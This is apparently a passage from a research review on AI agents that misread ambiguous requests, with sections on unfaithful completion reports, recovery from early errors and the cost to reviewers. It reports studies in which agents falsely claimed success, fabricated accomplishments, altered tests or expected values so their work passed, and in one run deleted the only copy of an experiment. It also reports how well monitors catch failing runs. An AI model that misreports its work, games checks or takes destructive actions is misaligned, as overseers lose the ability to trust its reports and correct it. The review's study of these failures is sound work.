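| False claim that an action occurred | "I tested it on a phone," but the agent never did | Read the record of the run |
| Fabricated evidence | A list of 12 passing tests that the agent made up | Look for the test runs in the record, or run the tests |

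An honest agent can write the first kind of report. Checking it against the record of the run won't reveal the mistake, because everything in the report matches the record.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks like the reverse of the pagination example. An agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but visitors had to click a "Load more" button. The claim is false whatever the developer wanted, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code.

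An agent can also do real work on the wrong object and then describe it falsely. A user wanted a specific card on the screen to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. Because the agent described the result in terms of the user's request, the report concealed that it had changed something else. "I've added pagination" similarly hides the choice of infinite scroll, although that sentence is arguably true.

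Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real sessions (37.24 percent). They separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real changes and running checks that passed. Only 3.8 percent misstated whether or when an action had occurred, or what it had changed. Users may find false claims about actions harder to notice, so their true share could be higher.

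In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents make false claims about their actions. They asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, and used records of the runs to see which files each agent had opened. The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

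Agents' reports seem reliable when they admit a shortfall. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built or improved other agents, the evidence didn't support nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. In one of the nine unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol described what its final program did in two test cases, although it had never run the version it delivered.

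There is less evidence about fabrication. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Thirty of the 249 failed finite element submissions contained a borderline form of fabrication, in which the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or its interpretation of the result instead of the code. In one, Kimi K3 made a test pass by replacing a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

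### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. It covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. A program compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one and recorded 1,730 failures. A failure counted as false success if the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund, and didn't admit a problem.

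False success accounted for 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom. Across models, it ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning often included arguments for why an action should have worked, but no check that it had.

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and check the result. A customer whose phone still has no connection can tell the agent so, even if the agent is sure it has fixed the problem. Such outside information breaks the third premise of the shared-reading argument. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the study's only such setting and has just 15 cases of false success. Agents also acknowledged failure or handed the customer over in 79 percent of telecom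 failures, which could have more to do with the tasks than with the customer's ability to check.

The label "false success" can include accurate reports of the wrong work. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation and correctly reports which one it canceled, the study counts this as a false success because the database is wrong and the message claims a completed action. Counting such cases would require labeling the conversations again.

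Data from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as managing payments and playlists, contain clearer examples of false claims. Some agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish, and they recorded success in 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed runs. The strongest signs of false success were long series of requests that only read data, which suggests that many of these agents had not made the required changes. The 75.8 percent figure comes from older models and leaves out agent designs that always record success.

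Five language models did badly at judging the customer-service conversations. The study measured them by AUROC, here the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Three judges rated conversations as more complete when the agent used confident language, whatever the outcome. Hiding the agent's closing message gave the best result.

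These judges were older models, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the run. With a guide to common kinds of false claim, it caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. With only a general request to look for such claims, it caught 60 percent. A judge of this kind can find reports that don't match the work, but an accurate report of infinite scroll would contain no false claim for it to flag.

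### A report that exposes the reading

A typical completion report for the meme page might read as follows (both versions here are invented):

> Done! I've added pagination to the trending memes page, so visitors can now browse more memes smoothly. I tested the feature and everything works.

All of this could be true, and a developer who wanted numbered pages would have no reason to object. A more useful version would be:

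> The meme page now loads 20 more memes whenever a visitor nears the bottom. It has no page numbers or "next" button. I took "paginate" to mean infinite scroll, though it could also mean numbered pages. I chose scrolling because the project already had a function that fetches the next batch, but numbered pages could use that function too. I loaded the second and third batches in a desktop browser, and both worked. I didn't test the page on a phone or check what happens when the memes run out. My tests don't show whether you wanted scrolling. If you'd prefer numbered pages, I can keep the code that fetches memes and replace the part that responds to scrolling.

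The first paragraph describes what a visitor will see, without using the developer's ambiguous word. The second names the reading the agent adopted and the one it rejected. The plan in the real session also mentioned scrolling, but naming numbered pages as an alternative shows that there was a choice.

The last paragraph separates what the agent tested from what it didn't. An agent should list only checks it ran on the version it is delivering. In 15 of the failed finite element submissions, the agent changed its code after testing and submitted it without retesting.

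An agent can't list an alternative it never noticed, and a template with a space for "alternatives considered" may just prompt it to invent one. A plain description of the result is more reliable, because a developer who reads "no page numbers and no 'next' button" can notice the mistake even if the agent never thought of numbered pages. The agent still has to mention what is missing, and it is more likely to do so if it describes how a visitor gets from one batch of memes to the next.

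Asking for disclosure doesn't guarantee it either. Smyth and colleagues told agents to report how they scoped the review, but the agents disclosed the gap in only 152 of the 774 incomplete runs.

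## Whether a wrong goal can be repaired later

An agent that misreads a request at the start of a run may have dozens of steps left to correct itself, but researchers who study long runs often doubt that it will. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, conclude that an agent "cannot see the error it has made, and so cannot find its way back".

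To repair a wrong goal, the agent has to replace its reading ĝ with the intended goal g* and then deliver work that satisfies g*. On the meme page, this could happen in three ways. The agent could reread "could we paginate?" and realize unprompted that it might mean numbered pages. It could find something in the project that contradicts infinite scroll, such as an existing test that clicks a "next" button. Or the developer could see the scrolling page and object.

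Whichever way it happens, evidence against the reading has to reach the agent (with probability d), the agent has to change its reading in response (a), and the right work has to be still possible (f). The probability of repair is then:

P(repair) = d × a × f

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose f is 0.9 for the meme page. If nothing in the project favors numbered pages, d might be 0.05 and a might be 0.5, so the chance of repair is about 2 percent. If the developer objects, d is 1 and a might be 0.9, which raises the chance to 81 percent. Repair could therefore be very unlikely when an agent works alone but quite likely once somebody complains.

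### Early errors and lock-in

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on timing, from 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which attempted 89 tasks in each of three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and settled the labels. They marked three points in each run.

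| Point in the run | What it marks | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The mistake that, looking back, determined the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The step after which no successful correction appears | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first evidence of the error, such as an error message | About 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first quarter or so. Within a run, the median gap between the error and lock-in was one step, although the table's figures for the two are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39.1 percent of the runs and a gap of more than ten steps in 20 percent (239 runs).

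These figures can't show whether the agents could have recovered, because they cover only runs that ended in failure. Each of those runs must have a point after which nobody saw a successful correction. A run in which the agent made a serious error at step 7 and fixed it at step 40 would be among the successes. Zhao and colleagues say at the outset that they call an error unrecoverable only because they observed no recovery, but they later describe recovery after lock-in as "impossible".

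One of their examples shows why the difference matters. An agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder in which the program Git records version history. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent began working in the wrong folder. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6. At step 23, after the agent had written all the pages, Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. The agent might still have been able to find the right folder and copy the pages into it with a few commands.

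Errors are also common in runs that succeed. Of the 610 successful runs in the same collection, 71 percent included at least one error that the agent recovered from, and the median recovery took five steps.

### False premises and misread goals

The most common cause of decisive errors was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This accounted for 30.7 percent of the failures, or about 363 runs. Only some of those agents will have misread the goal, because many assumptions about the environment are unrelated to what the requester wants.

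In one case, an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The message meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. It knew where the requester wanted the folder but had a false belief about the computer.

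Some misread goals may instead fall under "specification neglect" (14.9 percent), the label for agents that ignored or forgot a stated requirement. The published categories don't separate misread goals from other errors, so the study can't show whether misread goals lock in earlier or later.

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence on whether an outside observer could catch an error in time. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, and judge whether each had already passed lock-in. This monitor caught 18.2 percent of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given its main requirements. It raised few false alarms, but it flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in.

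The requirements helped the monitor most with errors it could detect only by comparing the agent's work with the task. The share of errors it caught rose from 3 to 22 percent for ignored requirements and from 15 to 32 percent for false premises. The share rose only from 38 to 42 percent for errors caused by an obstacle in the environment, since the agent's struggles already made those errors visible.

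A monitor needs the intended goal to detect that an agent is pursuing the wrong one. In this experiment, the requirements came from a written task. If the developer wrote only "could we paginate?", even a monitor with the full request would have no requirement that infinite scroll violates.

### Recovery alone and with feedback

Rahman and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs and checked whether the agent solved the task anyway. Their collection, TRAVERSE, covers command-line tasks, software bug fixes and biological data analysis. About 1,125 runs contained an identifiable first mistake, and in 69.5 percent of those the agent never recovered. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because the environment returned an error message, and they caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven.

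The 69.5 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72 percent of the bug-fixing tasks but only 19 percent of the command-line tasks, and command-line runs with a mistake were about three times as common. If the two groups had been the same size, about 54 percent of the runs would have failed to recover.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In bug fixing, a failing test can reveal an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the repair. Agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76 percent of the bug-fixing runs, yet most of those runs still ended well. In the command-line runs, agents usually noticed the mistake but did not recover. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. This is a comparison between runs, not an experiment,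 and the researchers call their recovery results directional because the samples are fairly small.

The definition of a mistake also makes recovery look rarer. A step counts only if it takes the agent away from any path that could still solve the task, which excludes many small slips. Annotators also judged each step by the evidence the agent had at that point. By this standard, infinite scroll might not be a mistake, because it was a reasonable reading of the request. TRAVERSE could therefore miss cases in which an agent makes a plausible but wrong guess about an ambiguous request.

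The study reports that 84.1 percent of failed command-line and bug-fixing runs ended on a step that looked correct. This supports the idea that agents finish the wrong task without obvious errors, but less strongly than it seems to. In about 43 percent of all failed runs, the annotators found no single mistaken step, so those runs end on a correct-looking step by definition. Excluding them lowers the share to roughly 70 percent, calculated from the published figures. A final step can also look correct because it does something harmless, such as listing the files in a folder.

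*Failure as a Process* and TRAVERSE both took many of their command-line runs from CodeTracer, a public collection, so their agreement about early, uncorrected mistakes is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of runs would be.

### Why the recovery rates differ

Other studies give more optimistic figures. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the individual mistakes in 50 failed runs. Besides the one critical mistake in each run, they marked 331 others, of which the agents later repaired 205. This figure is approximate because the annotators often disagreed about what later happened to a mistake (kappa = 0.38).

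In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using desktop programs and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, usually within two or three steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no sign of having recognized the error. For example, it might keep switching between two product pages and then choose the right product.

*CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which an agent took over a failed run on a desktop computer at a point up to 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. The agent received the earlier history as if it were its own, with no warning that anything was wrong. The best of the six agents tested noticed the mistake in 44.0 percent of cases.

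| Source | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A successful run included an error that the agent overcame | 71% of successful runs |
| Qi and colleagues | The agent repaired a mistake that wasn't the critical one | 61.9% of those mistakes |
| Duan and colleagues | The agent resolved an error, whether or not it finished the task | 51.7% of errors |
| Rahman and colleagues | The agent solved the task after its first mistake | 30.5% of runs with a first mistake |
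| Hu and colleagues | At least one of three attempts completed the task after a takeover | At most 25.5% of cases |

Most of the variation comes from which errors each study includes. *TRAJDEBUG* leaves out the mistakes that decided the outcome, while *CUA-RECOVERY* starts only from mistakes that an earlier agent had failed to fix. Agents can also resolve an error and still fail the task. In the desktop and web study, agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but 18.0 percent of those in which they recovered from only some.

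All these rates pool different kinds of error. Duan and colleagues' overall rate, for instance, includes misinterpreted requirements, but also failed tool calls and text typed into the wrong field. TRAVERSE has a category called "misread the goal", but Rahman and colleagues give no recovery rate for it. Such a rate would be unreliable anyway, because their two automated judges often chose different labels at that level of detail (kappa = 0.30). The judges never used the taxonomy's category for agents that guess at an ambiguous instruction when they should have asked, perhaps because the benchmark tasks were mostly clear.

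Neither TRAVERSE nor *Failure as a Process* shows how often agents repair a misread goal. To measure this directly, researchers could write ambiguous requests, record the intended meaning of each, and wait until an agent had committed to a different meaning. They could then contradict that reading through a file, an error message or a person, or not contradict it, and compare how often the agent changed course.

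### The obstacles to repair

The obstacles to repairing a misread goal build on each other roughly in the order in which they arise during a run.

#### Nothing contradicts the reading

The agent may never receive any evidence that it chose the wrong goal. Building infinite scroll by mistake produces no error message, and tests that the agent writes itself are based on the same misreading. This is probably why misread goals are harder to repair than most coding errors. In many of TRAVERSE's bug-fixing runs, agents recovered with the help of error messages and tests, which usually show whether code works, not whether it is what the requester wanted. The 72 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often agents recover from misread goals in software projects, though nobody has measured that rate.

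#### The agent explains the evidence away

Even when an agent meets evidence that contradicts its reading of the task, it may interpret that evidence to fit the reading. Qi and colleagues describe a simulated airline customer who wanted to stay within a $200 budget and asked about upgrading only the outbound flight to business class. The agent said this would cost $152, but the airline's rules, which were in the agent's instructions, required the same class on every flight in a reservation. When the agent tried to make the change, the system priced both flights in business class, and the $725 total exceeded the customer's gift card balance.

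The price was a clue that the plan was invalid, but the agent treated it as a payment problem. It tried another gift card, proposed splitting the payment and retried a card that had already failed. It handed the customer to a human employee 20 steps after its original offer. Although the agent had overlooked a rule rather than misread an ambiguous request, a wrong goal could persist in the same way. If the meme-page developer had asked why there was no "next" button, an agent committed to infinite scroll might have added a button that scrolls down.

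In 24 percent of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agents spent most of their steps after lock-in repairing the wrong problem. These attempts had a median length of 21 steps and made up 39 percent of all steps after lock-in.

Successful and failed runs contained visible signs of error about equally often (74 and 72 percent). Among runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one in 92 percent of the successful runs and 37 percent of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery depends more on acting on a sign than on receiving one. But they counted only responses before lock-in, and in a typical failed run the first sign appeared after lock-in. Agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond, so part of the gap comes from how the study counted responses.

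#### The original wording drops out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, so in a long run the harness may discard old material or have a model summarize it. Suppose a summary of the meme-page session reads, "The user asked for infinite scroll. The loading function is finished." The summary omits the words "could we paginate?", so even an agent that carefully rereads its instructions will find no ambiguity. A handover note to a subagent can have the same effect.

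*CUA-RECOVERY* shows that an agent can lose the evidence of its mistake even when it still has the instruction. Its agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots. Errors took a median of 17 steps to become apparent, and by then the screenshot that showed the mistake was often gone or about to drop out of view. In one case, an agent used records from the wrong year. Once the screenshot showing the year is out of view, nothing in the copied figures shows which year they came from.

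There is little direct evidence that summaries turn a guess into an instruction. Memory problems made up only 1.2 percent of the classified mistakes in TRAVERSE, and the judges never used the category for summaries that omit necessary details. But the bug-fixing and command-line runs averaged only about 30 steps, so many may have been too short to need a summary. A judge who saw only a summary stating the wrong goal might also have no reason to call it a mistake.

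#### Later work depends on the wrong reading

The longer an agent works on the wrong goal, the more it has to redo. Suppose the right job takes n steps and the agent discovers its mistake after t steps. If a share k of the work so far depends on the wrong reading, the agent has wasted kt steps and will need n + kt in total. It can still finish within a limit of B steps if:

n + kt ≤ B

Suppose building numbered pages takes 30 steps and the agent has a limit of 50. If it can keep 40 percent of its work, such as the function that fetches memes, k is 0.6, and it can still recover if it discovers the mistake by step 33. If it has to throw everything away, it must discover the mistake by step 20. With a limit of 100, it could recover in either case even after finishing the wrong version. The formula leaves out the steps needed to remove old code. This kind of lock-in comes from the step limit,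 and someone could often undo it by giving the agent more steps.

In TRAVERSE, mistakes clustered. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in bug fixing and 5.3 percent in command-line work. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4 and 58.1 percent. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from one step to the next, and the automated judges labeled a growing share of later mistakes as consequences of earlier ones. But difficult tasks also produce many unrelated errors close together, so spreading may not explain the whole increase.

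A misread goal may not produce a cluster of obvious errors that would attract attention. Once the agent has settled on infinite scroll, it can carry out every later step competently, and there would still be plenty of work to redo.

#### Some actions are final

More time doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email to the wrong people or deleted the only copy of a file. In one TRAVERSE run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed the assigned task, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

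Actions like this were rare. An audit of the whole collection flagged 65 unsafe actions, about three-quarters of them irreversible. One of the two judges found 3 successful runs with an irreversible, destructive action, and the other found 14. The agents worked in test environments, where they could not spend real money or contact real people. Few episodes in developers' coding sessions were hard to reverse, which also suggests that this obstacle seldom arises in coding. It could matter much more for agents that make purchases or send messages.

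### Correction by a person

When a person points out the mistake, the agent no longer lacks evidence of it. Most logs of the developers' sessions don't show how the problem ended after such an objection, but in those that do, the agent usually fixed it.

The training data for *CUA-RECOVERY* provide stronger evidence that many runs that look doomed can be repaired. Hu and colleagues took failed runs, stopped them at various points after the root mistake and gave a model a hint. The first hint identified only the mistaken step. If the model still failed, the next hint also described the conflicting evidence and the affected data. The researchers kept an attempt only if a program confirmed that it had completed the task, and they collected 8,577 such recoveries across 377 tasks. Some recoveries required a stronger model.

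Recovery from these errors was possible, even though the original agents carried on from them and failed. The collection leaves out failed recovery attempts, so it doesn't show how often a hint works. A hint that names the mistaken step is also more precise than most complaints from users, who may know only that the result looks wrong.

Qi and colleagues tested a different kind of correction, restarting the task with advice. Another model read each failed run, identified the critical mistake and wrote guidance for the next attempt. With this guidance, an agent using GLM-5.1 succeeded on 55 percent of the airline tasks it had failed, 72 percent of the retail tasks and 32 percent of the bug fixes. With guidance based on a more general reflection, the figures were 27, 61 and 21 percent. The researchers report no results for retrying without advice, and the agent would probably have succeeded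 on some of these tasks the second time anyway.

One advantage of starting over is that the agent no longer sees its earlier guess. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The models tended to guess missing details, give a complete answer too soon and then keep relying on it after the real details arrived.

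Those models are now old, and they were writing replies in a simulated conversation, not working through long tasks with tools. Evidence from agents is more mixed. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, agents that learned the goal near the end of a run still did better on bug fixes, but not on tasks that required several software tools.

An agent can also accept a correction but carry out only part of it, like the shopping and video agents that left old selections in place after a late follow-up. On the meme page, an agent might add numbered pages when the developer asks for them but leave the scrolling on, so that page one keeps loading the memes from page two.

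## What it costs people to review wrong-goal work

The reviewer is usually the one who has to notice that an agent misread the goal. If the meme page crashed on loading, the review would be short. The error message would probably name a file and a line, and the developer could paste it into the chat and ask for a fix. A failed test is nearly as convenient, because it shows what the code should have done and what it did instead.

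If the agent misread the task and built infinite scroll, the tidy code, passing tests and completion report don't help the developer notice the mistake, because they all concern the agent's reading of the task. To check whether that reading was the intended one, the developer has to reconstruct the original goal, infer the agent's reading from what it built, and compare the two.

In many software teams, a colleague of the requester reviews each change as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it becomes part of the project. The requester knows what they meant, but a colleague who sees working code titled "Add pagination" may never learn that the requester wanted numbered pages.

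Requesters can also be unsure what counts as correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web agent. Participants' criteria for a correct result often changed while the agent worked. One participant noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable.

### The burden in minutes

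The developer working on the meme page reads the report, then scrolls through the page and reads the code. They spend much of that inspection checking whether the scrolling works, which is irrelevant to the real problem.

Even the requester can take a while to realize that the agent built something other than what they asked for, because they first have to rule out a hidden "next" button and a bug.

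The developer then has to decide which code to keep, such as the function that fetches memes. After a crash, by contrast, the developer can usually keep most of the code. The developer also has to explain the correction, including details missing from the original request, such as how many memes belong on a page and whether to remove the scrolling.

The table gives invented times for each part, depending on when the developer discovers the misreading. It leaves out the review of the numbered pages, which the developer would have had to do anyway.

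| Part of the work | Before the build (minutes) | At review (minutes) | After release (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan or report | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Inspecting the result | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Finding the divergence | 1 | 12 | 45 |
| Deciding what can be kept | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Explaining the correction | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 5 | 60 | 160 |

Before the build, the developer only has to read a short plan and object. The total at review matches the 60-minute loss assumed earlier for building the wrong design. The last column includes the original review, in which the developer missed the problem. After release, the developer may have to trace the problem from vague complaints, such as visitors who can't find a meme they saw yesterday, and other code may by then depend on the scrolling.

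If m is the chance that the reviewer misses the misreading and it comes to light only after release, the expected cost of building the wrong design is:

L = (1 − m) × 60 + m × 160

With m at 0.3, L is 90 minutes. By the rule for when to ask, the agent should ask unless it is about 94 percent sure of its reading, up from 91 percent when L was 60 minutes. The calculation leaves out harm to visitors. It also leaves out misreadings that nobody discovers, which take no further review time but may do the most damage.

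There are few real measurements to compare with these figures. Reviewers for METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge into the project. Four passed the original developers' tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for such tasks. The estimates are rough and the model is old. The instructions were also clear, so most of that time would go to finishing the right task. Work on the wrong task could take longer to fix, because less of it may be usable.

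### What reviewers notice

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared visible and silent failures in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, defective code that passed the automated checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

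The participants reviewed faulty code, not work based on a misread request. A misread request may be harder to catch, because trying unusual inputs can expose a bug but not a wrong goal.

In interviews before the experiment, one user of coding agents said they didn't look through much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". Another began checking more carefully only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Similarly, Baumann and colleagues report that users in real coding sessions typically find errors only when they actively inspect the output.

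Reading an agent's account of its work is quicker than inspecting the work, but the account can be wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant wanted a pizza and some extras in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Smyth and colleagues found that false reports like this one were common in the file reviews they studied.

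An accurate account of an agent's steps can also mislead reviewers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing a run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organized around the task's specification. A flowchart of the meme-page session would show a sensible series of steps towards infinite scroll.

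The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to what a reviewer needs to catch a misread goal. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the test was so small, but they suggest that listing assumptions can save a reviewer time without making the final decision more reliable.

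Professional code reviewers say they are more skeptical of AI-written changes than of human-written ones. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests by people and by AI. They found that 61.1 percent required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9 percent would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one.

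Many respondents also said they would rely on their own reasoning about critical cases, which takes longer than checking that tests exist. A reviewer who did this for the meme page might consider what happens when the memes run out and find a bug in the scrolling, without questioning whether the page should have that feature.

These findings are reviewers' own accounts of what they do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labeled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), only 3.42 percent of engineers' responses gave reasons related to the AI, though one engineer said they would follow its recommendation. Readability was the most prominent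 consideration, but an agent can write readable code for the wrong design.

Reviewers seem to react when a pull request's description doesn't match its code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by agents and found serious mismatches in 406 of them. Projects accepted 28.3 percent of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0 percent of the others, and the mismatched ones took 3.5 times as long to merge. They may also have been worse in other ways.

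### Reviewers' time

A reviewer also needs enough time to question the goal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 percent of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

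The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, but the number without one quadrupled.

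Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. An automated reviewer can find bugs in infinite scroll, but if it is given only the code and the agent's description, all its information about the intended goal comes from the agent.

AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after their first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. But an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite, found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of agents' pull requests, even those using the same dataset, reach opposite conclusions about review effort depending on which agents and projects they include.

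The company's developers didn't undo a larger share of changes as volume grew, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this is weak evidence about misread goals, because developers undo a change only if they notice something wrong with it. The study measures how much review took place at one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, not how many changes served the wrong goal.

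### Discarded and rejected work

Baumann and colleagues measured how much agent-written code developers keep. In sessions where an agent contributed code, 59.4 percent of what it wrote ended up in the developer's commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Excluding code that the agent itself later replaced, the share was 65.4 percent. The largest loss was code that developers deleted before committing, which made up 29.8 percent of the agent's output.

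Developers may delete code that served the right goal because it has bugs, because they wanted it only as an experiment, or because they changed their minds. They may also keep code that serves the wrong goal, either because they didn't notice or because they decided it was good enough. The share of discarded code is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that served a misread goal.

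The comparison between kinds of session has the same problem. When agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65.0 percent of their output survived, compared with 55.9 percent when developers and agents both contributed. The agents may have done better work, but Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have checked it less. Users in the agent-written sessions still pushed back about as often as others did.

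METR (2026) asked whether project maintainers, who decide what goes into a piece of software, would accept agents' work that passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what had written them. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

That estimate allows for disagreement among reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model scores 50 percent if the maintainers accept 34 percent of its patches.

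The maintainers rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code, and for failures of core functionality. Only the core functionality failures are likely to include misread goals, and these also include ordinary bugs. The benchmark's creators had already removed problems they judged underspecified, which makes misreadings less likely. The agents had one attempt with no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study shows that passing tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgment, but it didn't measure how often the agents worked on the wrong problem.

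### Cheap attempts

Unless an agent's mistake is obvious at a glance, the developer has to spend time reviewing the work to find it. This is true even when the agent works quickly and the developer can throw the wrong version away and try again.

Generating the wrong version has a modest but not negligible cost. Baumann and colleagues found a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour (an invented figure), the 60 minutes it takes to review and redirect a wrong version cost about three times as much as generating it.

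Generating more versions doesn't reduce that review time. Inspecting three versions of the page may take three times as long, and if the agent gets the same instructions each time, all three may have infinite scroll.

An agent may save time for the person who submits a change but create work for the people who review it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a generated change arrives without a rationale, proper validation or an owner. For example, someone could submit an infinite scroll feature to a volunteer project after a few minutes' work and leave the maintainers to find out whether anyone wanted it.

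Other contributors can also lose out. The paper cites a study of 294 software projects under growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without that pressure.

Discarding wrong versions also works only if someone recognizes them. Suppose an agent misreads 30 percent of ambiguous requests and reviewers miss 30 percent of those misreadings (both figures are invented). Out of 100 changes made from such requests, nine will go into use with the wrong goal. If easier generation raises the number of changes to 310, the same proportional increase as at He and colleagues' company, about 28 will go into use with the wrong goal. If overloaded reviewers then miss half of the misreadings, the number rises to about 46.

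## Ways to prevent or catch a misread goal

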